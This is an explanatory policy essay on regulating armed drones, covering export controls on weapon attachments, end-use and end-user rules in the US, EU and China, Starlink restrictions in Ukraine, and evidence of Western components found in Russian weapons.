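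In October 2022, six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They also called for regulation, but said they had no objection to existing technology that governments use for defence. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes such efforts as very narrow in scope. The pledge binds only its signatories, none of which is mainly a drone manufacturer, and it has no penalties.

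Boston Dynamics also forbids its customers to weaponise its robots. A company can enforce such terms by withholding software updates, revoking access or going to court. This would be much harder for a company that sells cheap drones through shops than for one that sells expensive robots to customers it knows.

Open Robotics, another of the signatories, maintained the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software for building robots. Righetti and Boulanin report that ROS, which began as a civilian project, now supports the development of military robots through a version called ROS-M. Even if Open Robotics kept its promise never to arm a robot, it could not control what other people did with code it had already published.

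### When the flight software is open

The same problem affects flight software, which matters more for drones. Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, a free flight-control program for drones with several rotors, in one-way attack drones. The Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source ground-control software for almost a decade. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cite both cases as evidence that openness makes weapons easier to build. They add that military use isn't necessarily misuse.

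Open flight software makes an armed drone easier to build because it removes most of the difficult engineering. Keeping a multirotor stable takes a lot of specialised work, but someone who downloads a mature flight program gets that work already tested and documented. The risk therefore depends on how finished the software is and how much expertise a user still needs. Flight control software is much closer to a weapon than a theoretical paper about swarms is. Righetti and Boulanin also rank it as riskier than open software for a surgical robot, because it can move a harmful payload to its target. They compare robotics with nuclear and biological research, where few groups have the resources to build a weapon and strict rules govern the work. They argue that any motivated person can build an armed drone, yet robotics has no specific regulation and little guidance.

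The evidence doesn't show how much of the danger comes from openness. Righetti and Boulanin themselves say that falling prices were the main reason for the spread of converted drones in Ukraine. They also think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would do great damage, since open software lets people reproduce results and build reliable systems faster. They make four more modest proposals:

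- **Education.** Universities should teach dual-use risks within core robotics courses, instead of leaving them to a separate ethics class.
- **Risk assessment.** Funders could require researchers to assess how others might misuse their work, and conferences and journals could reward good assessments.
- **Limits on high-risk material.** Preprint servers and journals could screen papers, and software repositories could ask users to prove their identity and state their purpose before downloading certain code. Companies that make synthetic genes already do this.
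- **Red lines.** Roboticists should agree on uses they won't support, and could write these into licences.

Education and risk assessment cost little, and a university could start both immediately. But they would mainly influence researchers who hadn't thought about misuse, and wouldn't stop an armed group from getting the technology. Restricting downloads might, but only for software that isn't public yet. Thousands of people already have copies of mature flight software, which is among the riskiest material by the paper's own reasoning. Restrictions would be more useful for the next generation of tools, such as general-purpose AI models that can control many kinds of robot.

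A project that wrote red lines into its licence, such as a ban on weapons, would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because standard open-source licences allow anyone to use the software for any purpose. Some contributors would probably leave. Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-imposed rules may not be a strong enough legal basis to hold violators to account. One advantage of such rules is that they apply in every country.

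Open software limits what a vendor's safeguard can do, because the safeguard works only on drones that run the vendor's software. A person who assembles a drone from separate parts, with an open flight controller such as Pixhawk, has an aircraft that never had the safeguard. EU law exempts drones that people build for their own use from the class requirements, unless they come as a single ready-to-assemble kit. Their pilots must still follow the operating rules on explosives and dropped material.

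The usual defense of built-in safeguards is that most people who break the rules aren't attackers. In January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, a man flew a small drone to see the damage, despite FAA flight restrictions in the area, and carelessly hit a firefighting aircraft. Warnings and automatic limits suit people like him. Safeguards also help indirectly against hostile users. If nearly every ordinary drone broadcasts its identity, the police have a reason to act when one near a stadium doesn't.

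This is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but it applies more to airspace violations than to weapons, because people often fly into restricted airspace by accident, while attaching a bomb is deliberate. The nearest thing to a careless weapon user is probably a hobbyist who mounts a flamethrower on a drone for his video channel, and a $25,000 fine may well be enough to deter him.

A safeguard against arming would have to distinguish weapons from other payloads. A flight controller can detect that a drone is 2 kg heavier than usual, but the weight doesn't show whether the load is medicine or explosive. A manufacturer could design the payload connection to accept only modules it has approved, but it would then lose much of the benefit of open payload standards and would have to decide which modules are weapons.

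## Controlling the attachments

Some people would control the part that does the harm and leave the aircraft largely alone, because a person who examines an attachment can often distinguish medicine from explosives, while a flight controller cannot. Rocket launchers and warheads have almost no civilian use, so controlling them affects few lawful buyers apart from armed forces, which are used to export licences.

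If one cargo-drone buyer in 10,000 intends to arm the aircraft, an export office that licenses the drones will handle 9,999 harmless applications for every dangerous one, and the dangerous one will look much like the rest. Almost everyone who applies for a rocket launcher wants to fire rockets, so officials who license launchers can concentrate on who the buyer is. A rule on launchers also stays useful for longer than an endurance threshold, because a launcher is still a weapon when ordinary drones start to fly for longer.

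### Launchers, racks and brackets

US export law already works largely this way. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other "defense articles" on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. The current eCFR text of *The United States Munitions List* includes bomb racks, rocket launchers, missile rails, weapon pylons and the adapters that join a pylon to a launcher in its aircraft category. The same category covers fire-control computers and the units that connect a weapon to an aircraft electronically. Rockets and warheads are in a separate category.

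Because the list names these parts, a launcher is controlled even if it is made for a small, short-range drone. The drone's range matters only for an extra missile-technology label, which applies to racks and launchers for drones that can fly 300 km or more.

No list can name every part of every weapon, so many entries also cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) define this in two steps. The first step is very broad. Among other things, it covers any part, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a defence article, which would include every screw in a fighter aircraft. The second step releases a part if any one of these is true:

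- The government has already ruled that the part falls under the Commerce Department's rules.
- The part is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar basic item.
- It has the same function, performance and essentially the same shape as a part of some product that is in production and is not on the Munitions List.
- Its developers knew that people would use it with both listed and unlisted products.
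- Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

A company that relies on either of the last two needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. It also can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

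Suppose two companies make the same metal bracket. The first developed it only to hold part of a rocket launcher under a drone, and no civilian drone uses anything like it, so the State Department would control it. The second developed it for cameras, parcels and launchers, and has the plans to prove it, so the Munitions List does not cover its bracket. If the second company's bracket then goes into production on a civilian drone, the first company may be able to claim the third exclusion for its own.

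A customs officer holding both brackets could not tell which one needed a licence. This is a weakness of the test, but the obvious alternative is to control all brackets. The test works reasonably well for established manufacturers, who keep records and have a lot to lose, but it will do little about a workshop that keeps no records.

### When a weapon becomes part of something else

The 2022 regulations state explicitly that a defence article remains under control after someone builds it into an unlisted product. Otherwise, someone could easily avoid a rule on attachments by bolting a launcher to a crop-spraying drone. The Munitions List also covers the whole combination, because it has an entry for aircraft that are armed or specially designed to deliver munitions.

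The first rule has exceptions. The Commerce Department, for example, licenses wing-folding systems and some mission computers when they are already inside a military aircraft under its jurisdiction, but the State Department still licenses replacement parts. This exception does not cover launchers or fire-control computers. Under another exception, according to the Commerce Control List in eCFR, a commercial satellite can stay under Commerce rules while it carries certain listed military payloads, but anyone who removes the payload needs the State Department's permission because the removal counts as a new transfer.

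The State Department also regulates help with attaching weapons. An American who helps foreigners design, assemble, test or modify a defence article is providing a "defense service", which needs approval even if the work takes place abroad. Defence articles include foreign-made ones, so an American engineer who helped a foreign army fit its own rockets to its own cargo drones would need permission even if no American part was involved. This is probably the closest export law comes to regulating the arming of a drone, though it applies only to people whom the United States can prosecute.

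### Conversion kits, sprayers and removable cameras

Some attachments on the Commerce Department's list are not weapons. In the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Item 9A012, which covers civilian drones, has an entry for equipment specially designed to turn a crewed aircraft into a drone. The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, and even a light aircraft can usually fly much further than a cargo drone. Without the entry, a buyer could get a long-range drone by purchasing an ordinary aeroplane and a conversion kit.

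Item 9A120 puts the MTCR's rule on sprayers of more than 20 litres into American law. It covers drones "designed or modified" to take such a sprayer, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by shipping the drone without one. A separate item covers certain spraying and fogging systems made for aircraft, and their parts. Model aircraft for recreation or competition are exempt.

This rule burdens far more lawful buyers than a rule on launchers does. Crop-spraying drones with 40-litre tanks are now ordinary farm equipment. The January rule's exception for close partners eased the burden, although exporters who use it must meet notification and reporting requirements. Controls on attachments place little burden on lawful buyers when the attachment is a weapon, but a sprayer is nearly as dual-use as the drone.

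The August 2026 rule freed most drones with less than three hours' endurance from national security controls, but not those with certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation units. Steptoe quotes the Bureau's concern that adversaries might otherwise buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads". The Bureau was worried that a buyer would take the camera off and throw the drone away. The rule stops an exporter from avoiding controls on an expensive sensor by attaching it to a cheap drone, but it doesn't stop a buyer from getting a bare drone from one company and a camera from another country.

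The same rule relaxed controls on minor parts of military drones, including brackets, mounts, cables, chargers, docks and propellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said these parts provide no significant military or intelligence capability. Weapon pylons and launcher adapters remain on the Munitions List, so the controls on a mount now depend on what it holds. This makes sense for purpose-built mounts, but universal mounts are harder to classify, and open payload standards encourage manufacturers to make them.

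Import tariffs have also begun to depend on attachments. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) reports that since September most imported drones of up to 25 kg have faced a 25% tariff, but those with a built-in thermal imager face 100% on the whole aircraft. Imports from some allies face lower rates.

### One drone in four configurations

Any of these rules can apply to the same airframe. Suppose an American company makes a civilian drone designed to carry parcels. The drone matches the T-150's performance and can fly beyond its operator's sight. A customer in Brazil wants to buy one. The table assumes an ordinary sale with no licence exception and no suspicious end use.

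| Configuration | What determines its status | Licence for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Bare airframe | Endurance under 3 hours, range under 300 km | None |
| With a listed thermal camera | The camera | Commerce Department, for national security reasons |
| With a 30-litre sprayer | The capacity of the sprayer | Commerce Department, for missile-technology reasons |
| With a rocket launcher | The drone is now an armed aircraft | State Department |

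The camera has the widest effect on where the company can sell. According to the law firm WSGR, the company can export the bare drone without a licence to lawful buyers everywhere except a few places such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, though sales to some other destinations require checks on military users. With the camera, the drone needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

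Rules on attachments distinguish between these four configurations, as limits on range and payload could not, which is a strong point in their favour.

Removing an attachment doesn't always return the drone to its old status. Without the camera, it is a bare airframe again. But if the company altered the drone to carry the sprayer, it is still "modified" for that purpose and probably still needs a missile-technology licence, even without the tank. A drone altered for the launcher could also remain controlled after the launcher is removed, because the Munitions List includes drones specially designed to deliver munitions. New flight software to handle rocket recoil might be enough to keep the drone on the list.

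If the company sends the bare drone to Brazil and a second company sends the launcher, the launcher still needs a State Department licence, so the control still works. The main weakness appears if the customer makes a launcher locally or drops grenades from a winch meant for parcels, because then no American official will have licensed any part of the weapon. Attachment rules work when the dangerous part is distinctive and the buyer has to get it from a regulated seller.

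### Targeting computers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced a module that is less distinctive than a rocket launcher. Both armies use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using live video from the drone's camera, usually straight into a target. Pilots often lose the radio link near the end of the flight because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill.

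The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, an onboard computer that guides a drone in the final stage of an attack. Ukraine's Arms Monitor explains that the operator selects a target and the TFL-1 uses machine vision to steer the drone into it. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and that all of its first ten test launches hit. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who previously co-founded the pet-camera maker Petcube, told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that the system had made strikes two to four times as effective and raised the cost of a drone by only 10%.

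The reported prices are not quite consistent. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts the module at $100. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives 18,500 hryvnias, about $448 at the time, for a complete drone with the module inside. If $100 of that was for the module, the rest of the drone cost $348 and the module added 29% to the price. Azhnyuk may have had more expensive drones in mind, or the drone's manufacturer may have paid less than the list price for the module.

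The module is a bargain on either figure. The cost of each successful strike changes by this ratio:

new cost per hit ÷ old cost per hit = (new price ÷ old price) ÷ (new hit rate ÷ old hit rate)

If the module raises a drone's price by 29% and doubles its hits, each hit costs about 36% less (1.29 ÷ 2 is about 0.64). If it raises the price by 10% and quadruples the hits, each hit costs about 72% less. DroneXL (2026) assumed a price increase of 10 to 20% and got savings of roughly 40 to 70%. Given these savings, an army will want the module on nearly every drone, and a small tax or a slow licensing process won't deter it.

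Adoption has been fast. DroneXL reports that pilots have flown with the TFL-1 since March 2025 and that dozens of Ukrainian units now have it. A rival product, the Skynode S from the Swiss-American company Auterion, is going out in much larger numbers. It combines hardware and software that can guide a drone to its target when satellite navigation and radio are jammed. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones equipped with it. Janes (2026) reports that Germany is paying for the drones. Auterion's co-founder Lorenz Meier also created the open Pixhawk designs.

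American law would probably treat a finished TFL-1 as a defence article, since the Munitions List includes fire-control computers as well as guidance systems specially designed for missiles and bombs. Its components, mostly a small computer and software, are harder to control. The Fourth Law is also developing object recognition that runs on very cheap hardware. A computer board developed for general use isn't specially designed for a weapon, and neither is tracking software written to film cyclists, so the controlled item exists only once someone combines them for an attack.

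A rule on the finished module would still restrain companies that want to export it, which has some value because a tested product saves its buyer a lot of engineering. UAS Vision reports that new operators can learn to use the TFL-1 in about ten seconds. But the rule will have much less effect once software of similar quality is available to copy. A group that can't buy the module may be able to make a worse one.

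Autonomy is also moving from the attachment into the aircraft. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones in three months of 2026, according to a September report from Janes (2026), and most of the strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet's tracking system is built in, so customs officers have no separate guidance module to find.

The thermal camera may be easier to control than the computer. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists another drone with both a TFL-1 and a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, about 2.6 times the price of the drone with the TFL-1 alone. The two drones differ in other ways, so the camera doesn't explain the whole gap, but it probably costs much more than the guidance. However, a cheap thermal camera may not perform well enough to be covered by the export list.

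### Satellite terminals

Russia's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, is a very different case. By January 2026 Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones. A terminal let a pilot watch live video and steer the drone far beyond the range of an ordinary radio link, and the connection was hard to jam. SpaceX did not sell to the Russian military, so Russian forces got the terminals through middlemen, which export rules had evidently failed to prevent.

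At the end of January Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help. The company first imposed a speed limit, reportedly around 75 km/h, above which terminals over Ukraine lost their connection. The limit used a terminal's speed to infer what it was attached to, since a terminal in a trench doesn't move and a winged attack drone normally flies faster than 75 km/h. This was a crude test, because a slow drone could stay below the limit and a Ukrainian drone that exceeded it would also lose its connection.

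Ukraine and SpaceX then moved to a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers, companies and civilians had to register theirs, and in early February SpaceX cut off the unregistered ones in Ukraine. Russian military bloggers complained of widespread outages. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks later that month probably took advantage of the disruption to Russian communications.

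This was much more effective than DJI's attempt to keep its drones out of the war, because SpaceX could distinguish between the two armies. Each Starlink terminal has its own identity and has to keep connecting to SpaceX's network. The Ukrainian government knew which terminals belonged to its side, so SpaceX could disable terminals that smugglers had delivered months earlier, without finding or touching them.

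The TFL-1 has no equivalent weakness. Armies buy it because it keeps working after the radio link fails, but this also means that nobody can then tell it to stop. A manufacturer could design such a module to require a new activation code every month, but soldiers would be reluctant to rely on a weapon that might stop working in combat, and a buyer with enough technical skill might remove the requirement. Nearly all control over modules that work alone therefore has to come before delivery, whereas a government can correct its mistakes later with modules that depend on a live service, if the provider cooperates.

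Cutting off service works only if the provider cooperates. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack by naval drones. A provider can cut off customers and allies as well as smugglers, and it may be slow to act against anyone. Users also adapt to restrictions. In February 2026 Ukrainian officials said that Russia was pressing the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war to register terminals on its behalf. Russian forces also had other ways to control drones, such as radio relays and fibre-optic cable, although these did not offer the same combination of range and convenience.

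### Parts that turn a pistol into a machine gun

American gun law has tried the strictest form of control on attachments. A machine-gun conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic firearm fire continuously instead of once per trigger pull. Under federal law, a part designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for that conversion is itself a machine gun, so a person who has the part but no firearm is in the same legal position as someone with a complete machine gun. Civilians may not possess either unless it was lawfully registered before a ban in May 1986. The export rules are similar, since the Munitions List includes parts specially designed for the conversion.

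The law is clear and burdens almost nobody who has an innocent purpose. Police don't have to catch the owner with the device attached, and a seller can't argue in defense that it is only a piece of metal or plastic. A similar rule could work for drone-mounted rocket launchers, but not for general-purpose computers or satellite terminals, which also have uses other than attacks.

Even with these advantages, the ban has not kept the devices scarce. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives reported that American law enforcement recovered 5,454 of them between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. More searching may account for some of the increase, but the devices are also tiny, cheap to import and possible to make at home. A ban makes it easier to punish people who have such a part, but it restricts supply only if the part is hard to make or smuggle. Among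 drone attachments, a guided rocket is more likely to meet that condition than a simple release device.

Precise definitions also leave room for substitutes. A bump stock is an attachment that uses a rifle's recoil to help the shooter fire very quickly. The federal government classified bump stocks as machine guns in 2018, but the Supreme Court overturned this in 2024. The statute defines a machine gun by how the trigger works, and with a bump stock the trigger still functions separately for every shot, so an attachment with a similar result could remain legal.

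In October 2025 California turned to regulating the platform, passing a law that bans dealers from selling pistols that are easy to convert. Later that month Glock, whose pistols are most often fitted with conversion devices, announced that it would discontinue many models and release a redesigned series. It did not cite the law as its reason.

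## Controlling the use and the user

An export office can list rocket launchers, but it can't usefully list every small motor, radio chip and camera that might go into an armed drone. Supporters of end-use controls think lists of objects will always fall behind, because almost every part of such a drone is an ordinary commercial product until someone arms the drone. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, points out that users typically arm these drones just before an attack, and that the explosive may be the only military part. The company that sold the other parts may therefore have seen nothing suspicious.

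Supporters of controls on use and user would regulate a sale according to its purpose and its buyer. A farmer and a militia could order the same drone, and the law would stop only the militia. Such a rule also covers parts that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't depend on a drone keeping the same identity as its owners swap parts. The drawback is that someone, normally the seller, has to find out what the buyer intends.

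### From an order to a refusal

Under the EU's dual-use rules, Regulation 2021/821, a company in the EU can normally export a small drone without a licence if the drone is on no control list. The main exception is Article 4, known as the catch-all, which covers unlisted goods intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported from the EU illegally.

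The company may need a licence for either of two reasons. BAFA, the German export office, may have information about the dealer and tell the company to apply. Or the company may become aware of the purpose itself, perhaps because the dealer wants the drones delivered to a barracks. It must then report this to BAFA, which decides whether to require a licence. Suspicion alone triggers nothing under the regulation, although member states may pass laws that make it enough. (The law firm CMS, in CMS's *From a recreational item to military goods*, gives the test as whether the exporter "knows, or ought to know", which is stricter than the regulation's own word, "aware".)

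If BAFA requires a licence, it weighs sanctions, international commitments, foreign and security policy and the intended use. In politically sensitive cases it consults other ministries, which can take a long time. If BAFA refuses, the company can't ship, but it can challenge the decision in court. Other EU countries must consult Germany before they approve an essentially identical sale, so the dealer can't simply place the same order in Belgium. According to CMS, deliberately breaking the main export rules can lead to up to 15 years in prison, and negligence to a fine of up to €500,000.

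The catch-all is narrower than its name suggests. Its military part covers a sale to a country's army only if that country is under an embargo. Hayes notes that it also leaves out China, because the European embargo on China predates the EU and falls outside the legal definition.

The US Commerce Department's August 2026 rule eased controls on most ordinary drones but kept a licence requirement for listed goods going to military buyers or for military uses in listed countries. This was meant to avoid loopholes for military procurement, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). The countries include Myanmar, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to WSGR. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the purpose is, or very probably is, military, or if the department informs the exporter of it.

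The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a country (DLA Piper, 2026). A Brazilian customer who had bought a bare American cargo drone would therefore need a licence to resell it to the Venezuelan army, but might not apply for one.

The August rule tightened controls on some small drones. Item 9A012 used to exclude drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight but for less than half an hour. WSGR points out that the new version includes them, so the military end-use rule now covers them. The department seems to have decided that the buyer is a better indicator of danger than flight time. An older American rule also covers parts. Hayes describes it as applying to every item under the department's jurisdiction, listed or not, if the item is for use in certain drones or missiles in any of 22 countries.

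### China's ban on military sales

China's rule matters more than either of these for small drones, because Chinese companies make most of them. In July 2024 the commerce ministry lifted temporary controls on some consumer drones, but Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reports that the ministry also prohibited exports of unlisted civilian drones for certain purposes. In WorldECR's (2024) translation, a company may not export an unlisted drone if it "knows or should know" that the buyer will use it for the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, for terrorism or for military purposes. The military ban covers any army, whether or not its country is under an embargo. Such a sale is illegal, and the exporter cannot apply for a licence to make it.

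chinatechbite (2026), in *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, treated this ban as still in force in August 2026. China revised its drone controls in October, with effect from 18 November. Neither AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) nor Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports any change to the ban, so it probably still applies.

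The October revision mainly changed the treatment of listed drones. Those that can fly for three hours or more need a licence. Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and stay steady in 25-knot gusts, need only an export certificate, which Chen says the exporter can get by filing information before each shipment. The United States no longer requires a licence for most such sales, but China will at least have a record of each shipment, which could help an investigator later. Since the end of June, China's customs service has also made drone exporters name the overseas recipient and attach contracts and technical documents, according to Jp¥online's *China Tightens Export Declarations on Machine Tools and Drones From June 30* (2026).

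The 2024 ban covers complete drones but not the motors or chips inside them, and export rules don't affect buyers in the exporter's own country. China chose a much blunter rule for Beijing, one that doesn't require anyone to judge the user. AFP reports a ban on possessing or storing drones in the city from mid-November.

Controls on users also depend heavily on a government's alliances and rivalries. In August 2026 China began strict case-by-case reviews of listed drones and parts going to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, refuses dual-use exports that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. Germany introduced a general authorisation in March 2026 to speed up deliveries of military goods, including drones, to Ukraine and six Gulf states. Governments that disagree about which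 armies are legitimate customers can still agree that a rocket launcher is a weapon, so a shared list of goods is much easier to negotiate than a shared list of users.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and resolution 2370

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to assess how buyers will use conventional arms, including armed drones. Article 4 extends this requirement to parts and components, but only when the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a weapon the treaty covers. It would probably apply to a complete kit for an armed drone, but it would not apply to a reel of a thousand microchips.

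A government must apply the same tests to parts that do qualify as to complete weapons. It must not approve an export that would break a UN arms embargo, or one that it knows would contribute to genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If neither prohibition applies, it must assess other risks, including terrorism, and refuse the export if they are overriding. China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States, Israel and Turkey signed it but never ratified it, and Russia and Iran did not sign.

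Security Council resolution 2370, adopted in August 2017, reaffirms a binding duty from 2001 to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. It also condemns the flow of drones and their components to the Islamic State and al-Qaida, and encourages governments to disrupt the networks that procure them. This language is broader than Article 4 because it covers components even when they aren't part of a nearly complete weapon. But the resolution doesn't specify what an exporter must check or when an export office must refuse, so national law has to.

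### 900 kilograms of servomotors

In May 2021, for example, Philippine officials held a shipment of 117 boxes containing 900 kg of servomotors, motors that turn to a commanded position and can move a drone's control surfaces. The export declaration listed their use as robotics. Officials doubted this for two reasons, according to APLN's *Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Lorenz Fernando, the first head of licensing at the Philippine export-control office. UN reports had identified the same company's servomotors in one-way attack drones in the Middle East, and the model in the boxes had higher specifications, such as voltage, than civilian uses required.

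The servomotors were below the MTCR's thresholds, and the Wassenaar Arrangement played no part in the decision to deny the licence. Philippine law let the authorities stop any item they suspected was for a harmful use, and this was the office's first denial.

This is good evidence that a catch-all can work on a part that no list covers. Officials didn't need to prove the buyer was lying. However, they had unusually good clues, because investigators had already found the company's product in wrecked drones and the specification didn't fit the stated purpose. The goods were also still in the country where they were made. An official looking at a box of ordinary memory chips would have had much less evidence.

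### What investigators found in the wreckage

The largest body of evidence on such parts comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that examines weapons where armies have used them and traces the parts back through their sellers. CAR wrote the first half of a study that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published in September 2025. David Hayes, an export-control consultant, wrote the second half.

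Since February 2022, CAR had inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and recorded well over 12,000 components. About 300 companies headquartered in at least 24 countries or territories had made them, and 56 of these were American companies. Some of the parts were counterfeit. CAR could examine only what it had access to, often in poor condition, so the figures don't come from a random sample of the weapons used in the war.

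In a sample of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, CAR found that 36.2% of missile parts came from Russia, compared with 7.4% of drone parts.

The figures for the Shahed 136, the Iranian attack drone that Russia now also builds, are more striking. CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 drones of this pattern and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies outside Russia and Iran. Even if every unidentified part had been Russian or Iranian, foreign parts would still have made up about 69% of the total. But a count of components doesn't show how important each one is. Six of the 15 were Iranian, including engines, without which the drones could not have flown.

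CAR found no evidence that manufacturers had sold parts for these weapons directly to Russia after the invasion, or to Iran or North Korea, or that they knew about the military use beforehand. Diversion typically happened further down the chain, often at distributors, which buy parts in bulk and resell them. Hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. Many of those chains started in or passed through China or Hong Kong, though CAR found no sign that the authorities there knew about the diversion.

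In one case, a European company legally sold a Hong Kong distributor components that ended up in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. The distributor's listed customers were wholesalers in China, one of which had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009. A careful check on that wholesaler could have raised questions, but the manufacturer's direct customer was the distributor.

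### Sellers who don't know the buyer

The main objection to end-use controls is that they depend on what the exporter knows, and a company that sells through several layers of wholesalers may know very little. One European manufacturer told CAR that its signal relay had uses across many civilian industries, carried no serial number and went through many distributors, after which the company couldn't see who bought it, including online. Hayes adds that the original manufacturer often has information that would expose a suspicious order, but the distributor who receives the order doesn't.

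Information about controls also gets lost as parts pass from one company to the next. Britain has a control on aircraft parts that applies only to Iran. Companies that don't trade with Iran often don't record the control, so their customers may not learn that a part is controlled and can plausibly claim ignorance if they later resell it.

The cost of checking buyers is a further problem. Suppose a proper check costs €300, one order in 1,000 goes to a weapons programme, and investigators trace one in 20 of those back to a negligent seller. The chance of a penalty is then one in 20,000 per order, so a fine of €500,000 works out at an average of €25 per order. A seller who cares only about money won't spend €300 on a check to avoid an average loss of €25.

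Supporters of end-use controls reply that governments can improve these odds by telling sellers which orders to check. The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up a Common High Priority List, which now has 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms industry especially needs. The list creates no new offence, but it makes it harder for sellers to plead ignorance. If one in 50 of the orders picked out by the list and the destination were going to a weapons programme, the expected fine in the example would rise to €500, and it would be cheaper to check the order or turn it down. Since March 2024 EU exporters have also had to ban re-export to Russia in many contracts for these goods, which gives their distributors a duty too.

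The list covers the right things, since fewer than 10% of the components CAR checked, from three types of weapon, fell outside it. But the list has to be narrow for the arithmetic to work, and Hayes calls it a wide, poorly targeted net.

The restrictions seem to have made supply less convenient without cutting it off. KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation equipment for missiles, stopped importing from Europe immediately after the invasion but bought much more from China. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. This could mean that Russia was losing access to foreign parts, although it is only one missile and Russia may have wanted domestic parts anyway.

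Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in October 2026 that export restrictions were working but not well enough, according to BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»*. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a jet-powered drone that was shot down in August and contained Western parts made only months earlier. Governments also haven't used all their powers. *Majority of companies involved in Russian Molniya drone production unsanctioned, research shows* (Rushton, 2026) reports that most of the companies supplying parts for the Molniya, another Russian drone, were not yet under Western sanctions.

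Hayes proposes adding a new end-use control to the existing ones. It would cover both listed and unlisted goods, starting with those for drones, and governments could use it on more grounds than the existing controls allow. An exporter would need a licence if it knew of a prohibited use, had been told of one by the government, or had reason to suspect one. The last condition is the important change for the EU, because the EU regulation itself doesn't require a licence on suspicion alone. Hayes thinks Britain could adopt the control more easily than the EU could. Hayes also calls for distributors to be more accountable.

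This would probably catch more careless sellers, and the publicity might make others more careful. But as Hayes concedes, it would do nothing about components made outside the countries that adopt it. In April 2023, CAR examined a Shahed that contained a small power converter made that January. The converter's manufacturer was based in China, so the part could have gone from the factory to the drone without any Western company handling it.

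## Allowing modular weapons and relying on defence

Many armed forces conclude from leaks like this that hostile armies and armed groups will get armed drones whatever exporters do. They therefore prefer to have good modular weapons of their own and to spend money on stopping enemy drones. This position extends to weapons the foreign-availability argument that the US Commerce Department used to free small drones from licensing.

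### Why armies want swappable weapons

Small drones go out of date quickly, and a weapon designed for one model may not fit the next. Suppose an army has 20 kinds of drone and 10 kinds of weapon. If every pairing needs its own mounting, wiring and safety tests, the army has 200 projects. With a common interface, engineers adapt each drone and each weapon once, for a total of 30 projects, and a new drone adds one project instead of ten. The real reduction is smaller because engineers still have to check how a gun's recoil affects each drone, since it disturbs a light one more than a heavy one.

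Armies also dislike depending on one supplier. According to a U.S. Army information sheet, existing swappable payloads don't fit other manufacturers' drones, so a customer who wants a new ability has to wait for the original manufacturer to develop it. A common interface lets the customer buy from someone else, and the competition should lower prices.

The Pentagon has started to buy weapons this way. Its Drone Dominance programme, a $1.1 billion effort to expand American drone production, held a competition for warheads that small drones could carry. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, reports that officials judged entries from 17 companies partly on how well they worked with different drones. The five winners got only $10,000, but the Pentagon will present their designs to the programme's drone manufacturers as "preferred munitions".

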